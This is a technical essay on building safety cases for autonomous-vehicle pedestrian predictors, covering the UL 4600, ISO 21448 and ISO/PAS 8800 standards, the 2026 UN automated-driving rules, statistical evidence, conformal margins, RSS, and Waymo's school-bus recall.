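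The hard part of a safety case for a predictor is usually the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Suppose a developer claims that its vehicle does not hit pedestrians and offers a minADE of 0.2 m as evidence. Even if correct, this number supports the claim only weakly, because minADE measures the error of only the best candidate trajectory and benchmarks use curated tracks.

### Three standards

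UL 4600, which the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles and other products that operate without a human supervisor. It requires an independently assessed safety case and lists topics the case must address, including perception, machine learning, prediction and planning, but it sets no acceptable crash rate. It also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether the case's claims still hold once the product is in use. For example, if a case assumes that perception changes the type label of at most 2% of agents and the fleet records 5%, the assumption has failed even if nobody has crashed.

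ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without anything breaking, because a specification leaves something out or a component performs badly in certain conditions. The Tempe crash involved both. Uber's predictor had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber's perception system kept changing how it classified the woman. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such weaknesses, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The search for bends that make LaneGCN's forecasts leave the road is a small example of this for a predictor.

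ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to machine learning in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the learned component, the data used to train and test it, the argument that it meets the requirements, and monitoring after release. If a predictor is trained on curated tracks but used with a live tracker, its training data differ from the inputs it receives in use, and a developer following this specification would have to justify or remove that difference.

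### Which rules require a safety case

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two texts with the same technical basis. Both require a documented safety case of claims, arguments and evidence to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

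The texts differ in legal force. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which are expected to include the EU members, Japan and South Korea, and each recognises the others' approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to turn it into law.

The binding text, which will be Regulation 185, is not yet in force. Under a treaty notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, later than UN News expected, which was about a month after the vote. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and two classes of light vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, so it does not cover warehouse trucks or pavement robots.

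National rules are at different stages:

- The EU already has a type-approval procedure for fully automated vehicles, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).
- Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but still has to write much of the detailed legislation, as Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, explains.
- China is preparing mandatory standards that build on the global text with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).
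- The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force as of May 2026. In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments on the draft template, including its requirement for "a valid Safety Case".

None of this gives a developer a pass mark for forecasts. A UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes the rules as relying more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict tests. Manufacturers have to explain how they interpret "competent and careful", and the draft text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* does not presume that any one approach is better. A developer therefore has to propose and defend its own limit on missed crossings.

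### One claim, worked through

A safety case might claim that a wrong forecast will not cause a vehicle driving at up to 13 m/s (47 km/h) to hit a crossing pedestrian. A missing forecast must count as wrong. Otherwise, the claim would hold even if the vehicle hit a pedestrian it never detected, just as an undetected car has no effect on minADE.

With a delay of half a second and moderate braking at 4 m/s², the vehicle needs this distance to stop:

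13 × 0.5 + 13²/(2 × 4) ≈ 28 m

If the predictor also needs one second of tracking to estimate which way a person is walking, perception has to detect that person 13 m farther away, at 41 m. The forecast claim in the table uses the 1% braking threshold that applies when missing a conflict is 100 times as harmful as braking needlessly.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Perception tracks every visible pedestrian from 41 m away and never loses one for more than half a second | Annotated recordings, and staged crossings at night, in rain and beside parked cars | Annotators work from the same sensor data, so they can miss the same people |
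| Agent type | A wrong or changing type never removes crossing from the candidate futures | Replays of real crossings with the type switched at each moment | Rare types, such as wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles |
| Map | A map error never makes crossing seem less likely than it would with no map | Replays with crossings deleted and lanes shifted | Temporary layouts that no recording contains |
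| Forecast | When the vehicle is 28 m away, anyone about to cross has a crossing candidate with a probability of at least 1% | The share of real crossings missed with perception inputs, for each type and kind of place | Few recordings of people who step out suddenly or react to the vehicle |
| Planner | The vehicle brakes in time for every such candidate | Closed-loop tests with realistic delays, and tests with dummies on a track | Simulated pedestrians react differently from real ones |

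The claim about type is the easiest to test, because engineers can replay recorded crossings without using a car. A four-second crossing recorded ten times a second has 40 moments at which the type could change. Trying three wrong types at each moment gives 120,000 replays from 1,000 crossings. This kind of test would have exposed Uber's rule of discarding an agent's history whenever its type changed.

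The forecast claim is the hardest to support. A person who decides to cross when the vehicle is 15 m away gives no sign of it at 28 m, so no predictor can meet the claim for every pedestrian. The developer has to estimate how often people decide this late and argue that harder braking, or a lower speed near busy kerbs, handles those cases.

The table also leaves out people the sensors cannot see. If someone could step out from behind a van 10 m ahead, a vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in time only from 8.8 m/s (32 km/h) or less. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim that the vehicle slows down beside blind spots. NHTSA's investigation of the Waymo vehicle that struck a child near a school in January 2026 may show which of these claims, if any, failed.

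### How far would the vehicle have to drive?

A developer might prefer to skip the argument and simply drive until the numbers are convincing. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is exp(−λn). Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a vehicle has to drive about three million kilometres without a given failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure happens less than once per million kilometres. If the failure happens once on the way, the required distance rises to about 4.7 million kilometres.

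A large fleet can do this quickly. In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo was driving about two million miles (3.2 million km) a week. Deaths are much rarer, though. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that showing a death rate no higher than that of American drivers would require 275 million miles without a death, which is more than two and a half years of driving at Waymo's pace.

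Distance is also a poor measure of exposure. If a pedestrian emerges from behind a parked vehicle once every 1,000 km, three million kilometres contain only 3,000 such encounters. Driving that distance without a failure would show only that the vehicle fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers release new software every few weeks or months. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and a release the following month introduced a fault around school buses that earlier driving could not have revealed.

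Road statistics can therefore support a safety case but can't replace its narrower claims. As evidence for those claims, developers can use staged and replayed encounters. This lets them test thousands of difficult encounters in a few days, but they then have to show that the encounters resemble real ones.

### One error, several failures

Perception inputs have clear safety advantages, because scene context excludes impossible futures and can give earlier warning. Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards a crossing 30 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 13 m/s. If the predictor uses the map to forecast immediately that the person will cross, the vehicle can stop in time by braking at 2.8 m/s². If the predictor forecasts this only when the person steps out a second later, 17 m remain and the vehicle has to brake at 5 m/s².

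One perception error can corrupt several components at once. If the vehicle's estimate of its own heading is slightly off, a pedestrian on the pavement may appear to be in the road, or one in the road may appear to be on the pavement. The predictor then forecasts the wrong behaviour, the planner uses the wrong road edge, and a safety check that relies on the same map accepts the result.

Reliability engineers estimate the effect of shared causes with a fraction β. If the main system and its backup each fail in a proportion p of cases, and β of those failures have a common cause, both fail together in roughly:

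βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If the main system and its backup each fail once in 1,000 cases, and they fail independently, both fail together once in a million cases. If just 10% of the failures are shared, both fail in about one in 10,000 cases, about 100 times as often. A backup that uses the same detector as the main system shares nearly all of that detector's misses.

The predictor should keep using context, but the safety case shouldn't count two checks as independent if they use the same tracks. At Tempe, Volvo's own braking system would have been an independent check.

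### Models of perception error

Testing with real perception errors is slow if it requires realistic images and laser scans for every simulated scene. A perception error model skips the sensors. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, write it as:

PEM(W) = W + ε

where W is the true state of the surroundings and ε is the error that perception adds. They model three kinds of error: sudden switches, such as losing an agent behind an obstruction; random noise; and a bias of limited size. To build such a model, engineers run the perception system on annotated recordings, measure its errors at different distances and in different conditions, and then add errors with the same pattern to simulated tracks.

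The pattern matters as much as the average. Suppose a vehicle follows another, and its error in keeping the right gap halves at every step in which perception detects the car ahead but grows by 20% at every step in which it doesn't. If perception misses 20% of steps at random, the mean squared error changes at each step by a factor of:

0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 1.2² = 0.49

The error decays. Now suppose perception still misses 20% of steps, but each miss has an 80% chance of continuing into the next step, so a miss lasts five steps on average. Within a run of misses, the factor is 0.8 × 1.2², or 1.15, so the mean squared error grows without limit. A detection claim that gives only the average miss rate would not distinguish these two vehicles.

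Yan and colleagues give the general test. Let pᵢⱼ be the chance that perception switches from state i to state j, and let Aᵢ describe how the driving error changes in state i. The mean squared error stays bounded if there are positive definite matrices Pᵢ such that, for every i:

Σⱼ pᵢⱼ AᵢᵀPⱼAᵢ − Pᵢ < 0

Unlike simulation, this covers every sequence of switches the model allows. But Yan and colleagues deliberately simplify the motion of other road users to a linear equation, which works better for following a car than for anticipating a pedestrian.

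In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work on emergency braking for the argument that photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the error model has the right distribution. This condition is hard to meet because the model has to reproduce errors that occur together, and it contains only the errors that somebody has measured. A developer can test the model by running the same scenes with it and with the real perception system, and comparing how the vehicle drives.

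### Checking the map while driving

A vehicle can compare the stored map with what its sensors detect. It measures the sideways distance r between each mapped kerb or lane line and the detected one, then divides r by σ, the standard deviation expected from measurement noise. If |r|/σ is often above 3, the map, the vehicle's estimated position or the detection is wrong.

A single reading is not enough to raise an alarm, because normally distributed noise exceeds three standard deviations 0.27% of the time. At ten checks a second, that would cause nearly 100 false alarms an hour. Requiring three such readings in a row reduces this to about one every 1,400 hours if the errors are independent. Errors are rarely independent, since a position error lasts for seconds, so engineers have to set the rule from recorded drives.

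An alarm also needs a useful response. The vehicle could slow down and switch to a predictor trained without a map, or give more weight to candidate trajectories that ignore the lanes. If the whole area has changed, the company may have to stop driving there. After Waymo's cars entered closed motorway construction zones, the company restricted motorway driving until it had a fix, according to NHTSA.

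The check works only for features the sensors can detect. It finds a missing kerb more easily than a new bus-only rule, and it cannot confirm a crossing hidden under snow.

### Margins from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a forecast that contains the true path with a chosen probability, whatever kind of network made the forecast. It takes n recorded cases that played no part in training and measures the error e in each, such as the largest distance between the forecast and the true path. For a permitted failure rate α, the margin is:

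q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of e₁, …, eₙ

With 999 cases and α = 5%, q is the 950th smallest error. If that is 1.8 m, the planner stays more than 1.8 m from the forecast path, and the next person stays inside this margin with at least 95% probability. If the predictor gives several candidates, e can be the distance to the nearest one, but the planner then has to avoid a margin around every candidate.

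The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. A new city or a new detector breaks this assumption. The margin itself can also break it, because a vehicle that keeps farther from people changes how they behave. The recorded cases also have to use inputs from the perception system, or the margin will be too small for the tracks that system produces.

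Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all agents. If 1% of agents use wheelchairs, the margin could fail for every one of them and still reach 95% overall by covering 96% of everyone else. Calculating a separate margin for each agent type prevents this but needs enough recordings of each. An undetected person has no margin, so if perception misses 5% of pedestrians, a 95% margin covers only about 90% of those present.

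Conformal prediction needs a lot of data when the chosen failure rate is very small. For the margin to be finite, the number of recorded cases, n, must be at least 1/α − 1, where α is the failure rate, so a rate of one in a million requires 999,999 cases. Adaptive versions widen the margin after each failure and narrow it after successes. They can reach the chosen rate in the long run even if the data aren't exchangeable, but the failures may cluster, for example in the first hour of heavy rain. Conformal prediction is therefore good evidence for a claim about ordinary forecast errors, but poor evidence that a rare fatal error won't happen.

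### Planning for everything an agent could do

A fallback can work without predictions by planning for everything a person could do. An agent's reachable set is everywhere it could be after t seconds. For a pedestrian who can run at up to 3 m/s in any direction, this is a disc with a radius of 3t metres. The vehicle always keeps one manoeuvre ready, usually braking to a stop, that stays outside every agent's reachable set.

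The cost is easy to calculate. Suppose a 5 m long car brakes at 7 m/s² and approaches somebody standing at the kerb. Once it is closer than v²/14 it can no longer stop before reaching the person, so it has to get past before the person could step in front of it. That takes:

t = v/14 + 5/v

The shortest possible time is 1.2 seconds, when the car is travelling at 8.4 m/s (30 km/h). In that time the person could cover 3.6 m. The car therefore could not drive past anyone standing closer than 3.6 m to its path, at any speed, so on most city streets it would not move.

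Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, replaces everything possible with a reasonable worst case. For one vehicle following another, it sets a minimum gap:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. During that time the rear vehicle may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b or more. The front vehicle brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, no gap is needed. If both vehicles travel at 13 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the required gap is 16 m.

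The RSS formula does not use a forecast of what the front vehicle will probably do. In Cruise's crash with the articulated bus, an RSS check on the bus's rear section would have allowed from the start for the possibility that the bus would brake hard.

RSS still depends on perception, since it needs the other vehicle's position, speed and lane. Its parameters are also hard to choose. Raising B from 8 to 10 m/s² increases the gap by 2 m, and other drivers may cut into the extra space. For pedestrians, somebody has to decide how suddenly a reasonable person might step off the kerb, and an assumption lenient enough to keep traffic moving would not cover a child who runs into the road.

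It seems best to use the learned forecast for ordinary driving and an RSS-type rule as a minimum that the forecast cannot override. The safety case must justify the rule's parameters with records of how people move, and report how often people exceed those parameters.

### What companies publish

Companies describe their methods more fully than their results. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Favarò and colleagues at Waymo sort hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour or its operation in service, and explain how the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They describe the approach but do not present the safety case itself. In 2021 Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, published a framework of claims under the main claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, but it did not publish the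 evidence for each claim.

Neither company appears to publish how often its predictor misses a crossing pedestrian or how perception errors change its forecasts. Waymo does publish crash rates, which are better evidence of overall safety than any forecasting score, but crash rates alone cannot show whether a new release has made the predictor worse.

Most of the crash reports left out the candidate paths and their probabilities. The UN rules could improve this, because they require vehicles to store safety-relevant data. These records would help investigators most if they included the paths and probabilities.

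### A fix that needed its own evidence

A change to Waymo's predictor shows why a remedy also needs a safety case. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the company's cars already had long-standing features to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other agents' intentions. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the school bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

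Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. Between 5 and 17 November, after what Waymo called successful validation, the company installed software that no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. In December, it said it believed its fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

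Waymo cars kept passing school buses in Austin, Texas, where the school district recorded 19 cases, five of them after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

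The November fix may have worked as intended. It addressed one cause of the violation, an error about whether the car was blocking the bus, but the violation in that case had a different cause. Evidence that the original fault was gone would support the claim that this fault no longer occurs, but not the claim needed to protect children, that the car stays stopped for school buses.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query is not a finding of a defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The fix may still have helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period after the fix was longer.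 To compare the rates, NHTSA would need to know how many school buses the cars encountered before and after the fix.

The 12 citations came within about seven weeks, or 1.6 a week. As a rough estimate using the rule of three, two weeks without a citation would have been enough to show that the rate had fallen at all, but it would have taken about 18 school weeks without one to show a 90% drop. Waymo filed its recall about three weeks after completing the fix.

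Waymo later said that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is roughly 20 school weeks, which would support a tenfold reduction if the fleet's exposure and the level of enforcement had stayed the same. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, so a count of every illegal pass, penalised or not, would be stronger evidence.
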